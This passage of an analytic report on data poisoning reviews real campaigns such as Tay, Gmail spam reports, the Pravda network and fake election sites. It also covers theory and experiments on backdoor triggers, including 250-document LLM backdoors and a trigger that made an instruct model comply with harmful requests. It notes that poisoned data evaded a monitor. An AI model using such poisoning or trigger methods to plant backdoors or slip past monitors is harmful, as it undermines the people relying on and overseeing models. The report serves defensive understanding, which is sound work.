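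| Tay, 2016 | Abusive messages to a Microsoft chatbot | Make it post racist tweets | Probably |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Reports that spam was "not spam" | Get more spam through | None reported |
| Pravda network, exposed in 2024 | Millions of pro-Russian articles | Influence chatbots' answers | None shown |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Faulty program code | Damage AI models in general | None known |
| r/poison, 2026 | False stories on Reddit | Misinform AI systems | None known, but a search summary repeated one story |
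| Fake local news sites, 2026 | Endorsements of election candidates | Influence chatbots' answers | None known, but a chatbot cited one site |

### Spam reports and a chatbot

Gmail's spam filter is the closest match to the classifiers in this report. Bursztein (2018), who worked at Google, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that the filter combines a large linear classifier with a deep-learning classifier, a reputation system and other components. Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, hoping to train the filter to let similar mail through. They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how many false reports they sent or whether any attempt changed the filter. Even if one had shifted the linear classifier, the other components might still have caught the mail.

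Tay was a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, where users got it to produce racist tweets. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, blame the way Microsoft ran it, because the model updated itself on live Twitter data and nobody had to approve the new version. They don't separate what Tay had learned from what a user could get it to say within one conversation, so even this case doesn't show how much of the behaviour came from poisoning.

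### The dispute over Pravda

In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites, now commonly called the Pravda network, that spread pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project count cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites are awkward for people to use, and the American Sunlight Project concludes that their most likely audience is automated systems, such as the crawlers that collect text for training language models (quoted in Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*).

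A chatbot's developers may train it on these articles, which changes the model's weights, or the chatbot may find them in a web search while answering a question, which leaves the weights unchanged. Only training on the articles counts as poisoning in the three-move game. News coverage often blurs the difference. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but quotes NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, as saying that Pravda was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data".

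NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated Pravda's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a much lower rate, 5%, from a test that April. Four chatbots were asked 13 questions repeatedly from Manchester and Bern, and 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, four of them to support a false claim. The paper criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past chatbots' safeguards, and for treating answers that flagged a claim as disinformation the same as answers that repeated it.

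Nearly all the Pravda citations came in answers to narrow questions about stories that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The paper therefore attributes them to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable information, and reports little evidence of deliberate manipulation. But data voids and manipulation can occur together. Someone who wants to influence chatbots would do well to write about subjects that nobody else covers, and the paper acknowledges that people may create data voids on purpose. Neither test separates what a model learned in training from what it found by searching.

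DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looks for the articles in training data instead. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab couldn't check whether a model had learned them. Its method needs a large model without chat training, and the training data for the one it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

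It tested the same model on older propaganda. Given the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

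If a model reproduces an article, that shows it trained on the article, but not that it would present the article's claims as true when asked about them. Failing to reproduce an article doesn't prove that it was missing from the training data, because models memorise only part of what they train on. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the Pravda articles will skew later models, but its evidence shows only that developers could have used them. Some developers have deliberately excluded them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network's domains from its training data. Search remains a separate problem. In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers had found chatbots citing Russian outlets under EU sanctions.

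### Three campaigns from 2026

CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (October 2026) describes the most recent case, in which networks of fake local news sites, with names such as "Peach State Bulletin", covered races in at least 14 US states. The security firm VisionHeight found 460 pages, which repeated hundreds of times that a named candidate was the stronger choice on an issue such as housing or taxes. The chatbot Perplexity cited one of the sites as its first source for an answer. As with Pravda, this shows an effect on search. VisionHeight couldn't say who was responsible.

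Poison Fountain's stated aim is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. The project gives website owners links they can hide in their pages, which lead AI companies' crawlers to program code with logic errors. Artists had already used software such as Nightshade to add disruptive data to their images and discourage AI companies from copying them. It is unclear whether either kind of poison has harmed a commercial model, since developers may be able to filter it out.

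The Reddit group r/poison, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), such groups write posts that look like first-person accounts because AI developers value such accounts. The article says the groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

Lists of real-world poisoning often include demonstrations by researchers. The four prominent cases in *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) are Tay, Pravda, a 2018 research study on dosing the drug warfarin, and a case that includes 2023 work by Carlini and colleagues on LAION, a dataset of links to images on the web. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy expired domains that the links still pointed to, and so choose what later downloaders would receive. This proves that outsiders can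 alter training data, but not that anyone has done so to cause harm. Hershkovitz calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". That is true of the attempts, but apart from Tay there is little public evidence of damage to a trained model.

### What attackers know

The attacker in the three-move game sees the clean data and the learner's algorithm. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out how realistic such assumptions are. Of these, 71.6% said third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data were public. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to attackers, although every type of attack they studied was possible against some of the systems.

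Outsiders can still influence a closed training set through its public sources, because an attacker can publish material on the web without seeing the finished set. Among the participants whose training data were inaccessible, 47% used no public data, but 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources.

For these attackers, knowing how the data pipeline works is more useful than knowing the loss function. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that distributes state media, built many of its sites so that the text appears only after a browser runs a program on the page. Common Crawl doesn't run such programs, so DFRLab found only empty pages in its archive. The firms' paid press releases appeared on ordinary web pages, and Llama 3.1 could reproduce one release almost word for word. Whoever made the American election sites took more care and explicitly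 allowed the major AI companies' crawlers.

### What share they control

Research papers usually fix the attacker's share of the data in advance. Grosse and colleagues cite a survey of 16 poisoning papers, mostly about images. In 13 of them, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. In Grosse and colleagues' own survey, at most 11% of participants drew between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources. Most who gave a figure drew either a smaller share or a much larger one. The share of data from public sources is an upper limit on what an attacker could alter, because nobody controls all the public sources a company uses.

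The 3% budgets in many experiments on linear classifiers are easier to justify. So is the budget used by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, who showed in 2008 that an attacker controlling 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. But even 1% of the web is a lot. Each monthly release of Common Crawl has about 2 billion items, so 40,000 Pravda articles would make up 0.002% of one release. Their share of the text on a particular subject can be far higher, especially in a data void. For an attacker with a narrow aim, that share matters more than the overall one, just as the attacker in Example B only had to outweigh a small group.

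The share can also vary from one training step to the next. In federated learning, many devices, such as phones, train on their own data and send weight changes to a server, which averages them. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send harmful changes. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers overstate this risk, partly by letting a fixed number of malicious devices take part in every round. A real server picks devices at random. If it picks 10 out of 100, they calculate that an attacker must control 71 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. (The exact figure is 69 if the server can't pick the same device twice in a round.) An attacker with 10 devices gets four or more into fewer than 1% of rounds.

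Chen and colleagues then tested six backdoor attacks with random selection, between 1% and 10% malicious devices, and realistic differences in the devices' data, speed and connections. The attacks became much less reliable. On one tabular dataset, only one attack was consistently effective, and three others did far worse. On another, an attack worked well at one share of malicious devices, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same time, which the model's operator would notice. Adding malicious devices didn't always make an attack more effective. Several attacks on image and text data still succeeded, though the servers used no special defences. Chen and colleagues left out their incomplete results on indiscriminate attacks, which lower accuracy in general, so the study doesn't show how much of the research on those attacks applies to real systems.

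### Feature vectors that no email can produce

In the model, the attacker picks a feature vector, but a real attacker has to send an email or upload a file that produces it. Features often depend on each other, so some vectors are impossible. Suppose a spam filter has a weight of +1.5 for the word "free" and −2 for the phrase "free trial". The spam-labelled vector with the highest hinge loss has "free trial" but not "free", which gives a weighted sum of −2 and a loss of 3. No message can produce that vector, because any message containing "free trial" also contains "free". The highest-loss message a person could write has both features, a weighted sum of −0.5 and a loss of 1.5.

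Including impossible points makes an upper bound on the damage looser, but the bound still holds. The problem is more serious for an attack, which may be impossible to carry out. In the Dogfish experiments, for example, a real attacker would need a picture that makes the neural network produce the chosen feature values, and such a picture may not exist.

Poisoners have more freedom than spammers who want to sell something, because a poisoned message only has to reach the training set. But even ordinary spam has room for extra features. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several attachments of the same kind. The spammer put a list of reputable web domains in an earlier attachment, where the filter would read it but the recipient wouldn't see it. The spammer was trying to get past a filter that was already trained, but a poisoner could add features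 in the same way.

### Who sets the labels

Spammers normally depend on recipients to label their messages. The Gmail spammers instead sent the reports themselves, presumably from accounts they controlled. Bursztein also describes a black market in accounts, so the spammers could have had many. Still, they could only relabel messages that reached their accounts, whereas the attacker in the model can attach either label to any point.

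Other attackers don't need false labels. When a spammer pads spam with ordinary words to get legitimate mail blocked, recipients correctly label it as spam. A language model has no separate labels because it trains by predicting the next piece of text, so anyone who writes a web page that ends up in the training data supplies both the input and the answer.

### More than one attempt

The three-move game ends after one round of training, whereas Gmail's attackers tried at least four times in a few months and the Pravda sites publish continuously. Repetition lets attackers learn from failure. It also makes the poisoned share of the training set depend on how long the attack lasts. Suppose a filter trains on the last 12 months of mail, with the same amount each month. If an attacker poisons 10% of one month's mail, the corruption rate is only 0.8%. To reach 10%, the attacker has to keep up that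 rate for a year, which gives the defender more time to notice.

Defenders can also react between rounds. Bursztein recommends three precautions:

- Limit how many training examples any user or small group can contribute.
- Before releasing a new classifier, run it alongside the old one on the same traffic and compare the results.
- Keep a curated set of attacks and normal content that every new classifier has to get right.

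The comparison works best on individual predictions. In Example B, the average hinge loss hardly changed, but comparing the old and new classifiers' outputs would show that an entire group's predictions had reversed. The change would appear on the curated set only if the set included members of that group.

### What attackers want, and what it costs them

Among the six campaigns, only Poison Fountain clearly aims at general damage. Spammers want their own mail delivered, and the makers of the election sites want recommendations for particular candidates. Bursztein also reports people abusing feedback systems to hurt a single target, as when 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. Maximising average hinge loss on clean data is therefore a poor description of most known attackers' goals, though the narrower target distributions in the second section fit them better.

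Some campaigns may benefit the people who run them even if no model changes. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* cites research that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Publishing a large number of articles might help with that, regardless of how chatbots use them.

The model also ignores the effort and expense of an attack. Grosse and colleagues note that attackers act only when they expect the benefit to outweigh these, and an easier route to the same result is often available. Raff and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to change a patient's cancer diagnosis. An attacker with enough access to tamper with the scans a model reads could edit the medical record instead. Attackers can also poison a model without access to the victim's data. Nearly half of the participants in Grosse and colleagues' survey fine-tuned models from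 third parties, and an attacker could poison such a model before the victim downloads it.

Exposure can make an attack worthless. Once VIGINUM had identified the Pravda network, developers could block its domains, and TildeOpen's developers did. The people responsible may risk less. Nobody has publicly identified who runs the American election sites, and attackers could replace blocked domains with new ones.

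### When a worst-case model is useful

A worst-case model is useful for proving guarantees because they also hold against weaker attackers. But real attackers can do things the model leaves out. A limit on average loss doesn't protect a small group, and a limit for one round doesn't cover a year of repeated attempts in which the poison accumulates. Guarantees for a final linear layer also don't cover a feature extractor that someone poisoned earlier. A defender has to check for these gaps before relying on a guarantee.

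Raff and colleagues object to the cost of robust models. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of its predictions are attacks that all succeed, and a robust alternative is less accurate by z. If all errors cost the same, the robust model breaks even when

z = A × p.

If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are attacked, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. That threshold changes if attacks cause larger losses than ordinary mistakes, as they may for a bank that lends money to a fraudster. By the same equations, if robustness lowers accuracy by five percentage points and one prediction in 1,000 is attacked, a successful attack has to cause about 55 times the loss of an ordinary error for the robust model to be worth using.

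This formula suits attacks on individual predictions better than poisoning, where one attack can affect many predictions or none. But Suya and colleagues' results allow the same reasoning for the sphere and slab filters. On handwritten 1s and 7s, the filters added 1.2 percentage points of error when there was no attack and reduced the rise in error by 6.7 points under an attack with a 10% budget. If all errors count equally, the filters are worth using when the probability of such an attack is above 1.2/6.7, or about 18%. On Enron, they added about 0.3 points without an attack and reduced the rise by 6.3 points under an attack with a 3% budget, so a probability of about 5% is enough. The filters are therefore easier to justify on Enron, even though they leave most of the damage there in place.

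Raff and colleagues use their own judgement to put the probability of poisoning close to zero for an average company, and to rate it "unrealistic" or "impractical" depending on what the attacker knows. They looked for documented poisoning by attackers with little or partial knowledge and found none, but they had excluded cases that relied only on human effort, such as Tay. That rule might also have excluded the spammers' false reports to Gmail. Finding no cases under it is therefore weak evidence that companies are safe from cruder attacks.

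Their practical advice doesn't depend on the exact probability. They recommend cheaper measures first, such as having someone review new data and models before release, or cryptographically signing every sample and its label so that later changes are detectable. A signature can't help if the sample was already poisoned when it arrived, but it lets the defender return to an earlier version of the data. They recommend robust models for governments, for banks and for companies whose models many others build on. They also consider research on worst-case attacks scientifically valuable, even where it doesn't improve real systems.

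Large mail providers seem to belong on that list too. Gmail faced at least four big attempts in a few months, so its probability of being attacked is far from zero. But the thresholds of 5% and 18% apply to attacks that get a certain share of poison into the training set, and Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the four did.

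## Do the results carry over to triggers and large neural networks?

The linear theory also covers the last layer of a neural network if a hinge-loss learner trains that layer on top of frozen, unpoisoned layers. R and the margin then refer to the features those frozen layers produce.

The proofs no longer apply once training also changes the earlier layers. The stability and minimax bounds both assume that the learner finds the true minimum. But the training problem is no longer convex, so it can have many solutions, and the starting weights and data order affect which one the learner reaches. The features also change during training, so a margin measured beforehand may not hold afterwards, and the poison can influence the features as well as the weights on them.

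A linear classifier with a penalty on all its weights has only one solution, so retraining it fully on clean data removes the effect of any earlier poison. But developers train large language models in stages, and each stage starts with the weights from the previous one, so a model may keep part of what it learned from poisoned data in an earlier stage.

### Why triggers need so little poison

Clean training samples almost never contain a backdoor attack's trigger, so they barely affect the weight that the learner gives it. In Example B, where only a small group had a particular feature, the attacker needed one poisoned point for every two group members. If that feature is a trigger instead, the attacker has no group members to outweigh.

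Suppose the poisoned samples have the label +1, the value r on the trigger's feature and zero on every other feature. The learner picks the trigger's weight v to minimise

(λ/2)v² + η max(0, 1 − rv).

The result is v = ηr/λ up to a distance of r = √(λ/η), and v = 1/r beyond it. Any amount of poison therefore gives the trigger some weight, but the trigger has to outweigh the input's ordinary features. The table shows what this takes for a clean input with a weighted sum of −1, when λ = 0.1 and one training sample in 1,000 is poisoned.

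| Distance r of the poisoned sample | Weight v | Size of trigger needed to reverse the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 50 |

A single poisoned sample is enough to make the trigger work, and it doesn't change any clean prediction, because clean inputs have zero on the trigger's feature. However, the trigger is conspicuous, because the smallest one that works has size 10, while the clean points in Examples A and B are only 0.5 from zero. The smallest size is proportional to √(λ/η), so halving it takes four times as much poison.

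### A proof for one poisoned sample

An outsider may not know of any feature that clean data never use. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* proves that the attacker can use a random direction instead if the poisoned sample is long enough. Earlier proofs for a single poisoned sample assumed that the attacker knew all the training data or their exact distribution. In this proof, the attacker needs to know only the learner's algorithm, its constant C, the number n of clean samples, the length R of the longest clean sample, and a number B such that the trained classifier's weighted sums stay between −B and B.

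1. The attacker draws a direction at random and places one sample, x_p, at distance r along it, with the label +1. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given clean sample. With high probability, the cosine of the angle is between −τ and τ for all n samples, for some small τ.
2. Suppose the trained classifier gives x_p a weighted sum below 1. The poisoned sample is then inside the margin and pulls with full force. Measured by its inner product with x_p, this pull is Cr².
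3. The clean samples can pull the other way with at most CnτRr, and the penalty with less than 1.
4. If Cr² is larger than CnτRr + 1, the pulls can't cancel, so this classifier isn't the minimum. The trained classifier must therefore give x_p a weighted sum of at least 1.
5. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds B times x_p to an input. The input's weighted sum was at least −B and the trigger adds at least B, so the total is at least zero and the classifier predicts +1.

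Solving the inequality in step 4 gives the required length:

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

With 1,000 clean samples, 784 features, R = 1 and C = 1, a 95% guarantee requires τ of about 0.145. The poisoned sample must then be about 145 times as long as the longest clean one, so a sphere filter would easily remove it. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that every clean sample counteracts the poison as much as the angle allows.

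If the attacker knows a direction in which clean data have no component, τ is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C. The learner then solves two separate problems, one for the clean data and one for the poison, so the classifier's predictions on clean inputs do not change. For other directions, the paper proves only that the classifier's average deviation from the best possible one is at most n/(n − 1) times as large on clean data as on the poisoned mixture. This bound is useful only if the learner still does well on the mixture.

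In the experiments, one poisoned sample was enough to make a model give every triggered test input the attacker's label. This held for linear classifiers on spam and phishing data, and for neural networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and forest-cover data. Clean accuracy fell modestly in some cases and not noticeably in others. The poisoned sample was much shorter than the theorem requires, and for the spam data and CIFAR-10 it was no longer than the longest clean sample.

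These points may be hard to produce in practice. The CIFAR-10 trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image, which is probably too long for any real picture. A random direction has about as many negative entries as positive ones, but word counts and pixel values can't be negative unless the learner centres them first. The paper doesn't study whether the attack could evade filters.

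### Which triggers work best

In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) ask which trigger direction and strength an attacker should choose. In their model, the two classes have Gaussian distributions with different means and the same covariance, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The attacker takes a share of the training samples from the negative class, adds a trigger of strength α to each and changes the label to +1. The trigger's strength on test inputs is fixed separately, since a sticker on a road sign, for example, is limited in size.

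The best direction for the attacker is the one in which clean data vary least. A weight on a high-variance direction scatters the clean samples' weighted sums and raises their loss, so the learner keeps that weight small. The same weight on a low-variance direction barely raises the loss. The extreme case is a feature that never appears in clean data.

The attack also works best at a moderate training strength. For a learner that minimises squared error, the trigger's weight is approximately proportional to

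α / (1 + (α/α*)²),

where α* is the strength at which it peaks. Beyond that point, the learner can fit the poisoned samples with a smaller weight. The hinge-loss example in the table rises and falls for the same reason. In the one-sample attack this matters less, because the attacker can make up for a small weight with a larger trigger at test time.

Clean accuracy, by contrast, keeps rising as the training trigger gets stronger. At α = 0, the poisoned samples are mislabelled members of the negative class, which mislead the classifier. A strong trigger makes them easy to separate, so they interfere less with learning from the clean data. A defender therefore can't assume that a stronger trigger will lower clean accuracy.

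This last effect depends on having limited data. With unlimited data, the poison would mostly shrink the useful weights, which doesn't change the predictions they give. With fewer samples, the weights also contain random noise, which a stronger useful signal helps to overcome. In the example that Flynn and colleagues analyse, with about one feature for every three training images, noise accounted for a fifth of the variance in the weighted sums.

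All three results are proved for squared error. The proofs for other losses cover only part of the results on strength and accuracy, and their assumptions exclude hinge loss. In experiments on two classes of CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training set poisoned, the theory's predictions closely matched the results for logistic regression. All three patterns also appeared in ResNet-18, a standard image network, although the theory doesn't cover it.

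### How far the proof extends to networks

The one-sample paper also has a theorem for networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The theorem requires very wide layers without constant terms, squared-error training, and weights that stay close to their random starting values. Under these conditions, the layers distort lengths and angles predictably, so the attacker can calculate how long the poisoned sample must be.

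The attack is harder to guarantee in deeper networks. By the paper's formula, two perpendicular inputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.32 after one random layer and 0.49 after two. The poison is therefore less distinct from the clean data in later layers than it was at the input, so the clean data can counteract it more strongly.

The theorem shows that the network fits the poisoned sample at some point during training, but not that it still does so at the end. The proof for the test-time trigger has to assume that it does, and also relies on a very large trigger. The network has no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output, and the attacker can add so much of x_p that the original input hardly matters. Such a trigger is very different from a short phrase that changes how a language model continues an otherwise ordinary text.

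### 250 documents in a language model's training data

For language models, the evidence comes from experiments. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the attacker wants the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training.

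Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places and trained three models with each number, which made 72 models in total.

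They measured success by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing from at each step. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack never succeeded.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In earlier work cited by Souly and colleagues, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. The number of documents required hardly depended on the size of the training set, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

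A "near-constant" requirement could still grow somewhat. The number of poisoned documents needed was between 100 and 250 in every setting, while the training text ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, so the number could have grown by up to 2.5 times, or roughly with the fourth root of the amount of text. At that rate, poisoning a training set 100 times as large would take about three times as many documents. Larger models may also learn from fewer examples, which could hide some of the effect of the extra clean text.

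Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point and varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. Putting many poisoned samples in each batch, the group of samples used for one update, made the attack less efficient. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

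The number of poisoned samples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

It is less clear how long such triggers last. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's training on clean data, the German trigger slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted the poison. They did not test whether a trigger planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training, or whether more complicated behaviours need more poison.

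### When the count matters more than the share

Most of the linear experiments set the attacker's budget as a share of the data. This suits an indiscriminate attack, because clean samples counteract the poison, so the attacker needs more poison when there are more clean samples. But adding clean text without the trigger may not weaken a trigger attack, because the model learns little from that text about what should follow the trigger.

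The linear example can produce either result, depending on how the learner sets its penalty. If λ stays fixed as the dataset grows, the smallest working trigger is proportional to √(λ/η), so the attacker needs a larger trigger as a fixed number of poisoned samples becomes a smaller share of the data. If C stays fixed, the smallest trigger is proportional to 1/√(Ck) for k poisoned samples, and the number of clean samples doesn't matter. The example shows that a constant number of poisoned samples can be enough even against a simple learner, but it doesn't explain how language models behave, because they don't minimise a penalised convex loss.

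A budget of 3% is therefore a poor guide to whether a large model is safe from triggers. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 3% of the training data would be 7.8 billion tokens, about 19,000 times as many as the attack used. A defender who has ruled out poisoning on that scale could still miss the attack's 250 documents.

Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect by themselves, but when training also included 100,000 similar clean examples, the model gave German answers to 72% of prompts containing the trigger. Screening can also fail. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful training data passed a monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

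### How much poison lowers ordinary performance

The share matters more for performance without a trigger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models with different shares ε of corrupted tokens and measured the increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase was approximately proportional to εᵃ, where the exponent a was not a whole number. Their ε corresponds to η here because it is a share of all the training data.

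This is surprising because a smooth training problem should normally give an exponent of 2. A small amount of poison moves the learned weights by a distance proportional to ε. At the minimum of the clean loss, the surface is flat, so a small move of that size raises the loss only by an amount proportional to ε². Halving the poison should therefore cut the damage to a quarter. (The argument doesn't apply if the learner starts away from the minimum of the clean loss. In the third section's example with λ = 2, the strong penalty held the classifier away from that minimum, and the damage grew in proportion to η.)

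Halder and colleagues show how rare, extreme samples can produce other exponents. They use a linear regression model in which the chance of a value above t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme values. The learner caps values at τ. A higher cap preserves more useful information from rare clean samples but also lets each poisoned sample do more harm. The best cap and the damage that remains with it both depend on how much poison there is.

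If clean data are scarce relative to the number of features, some features have only a few clean samples. One poisoned sample can then cause a large error on its feature, proportional to τ, and a share of features proportional to ε suffers this. Apart from constants, the total damage is τ^(−q) + ετ², and the best cap reduces it to

ε^(q/(q + 2)).

If clean data are plentiful, every feature has many clean samples that dilute the poison. The error on each feature is then proportional to ετ, and the best cap gives

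ε^(2 − 2/q).

For q = 2, the exponent is 0.5 with scarce data and 1 with plentiful data, so cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 10 or 100, respectively. The same cut reduces the damage by a factor of 10,000 in a smooth problem. Even with a larger dataset, no single law holds for every amount of poison.

The link to language models is less certain. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like a cap, because the model doesn't have time to learn some of the weaker patterns in the data. In their experiments, the exponent increased with model size at comparable points in training, so damage in larger models fell faster as the poison became rarer. Their theory predicts an exponent between 1 and 2 for large models that train for long enough, but it relies on unproved assumptions about training. They also warn that the law may not extend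 to very small shares of poison.

Souly and colleagues poisoned only 0.00016% of the training data, a far smaller share than in these experiments. If the power law held at that share, the damage would be about 6,000 times smaller than at 1% poison with an exponent of 1, and about 80 times smaller with an exponent of 0.5. A developer who checks only a model's ordinary performance could therefore easily miss a working trigger.
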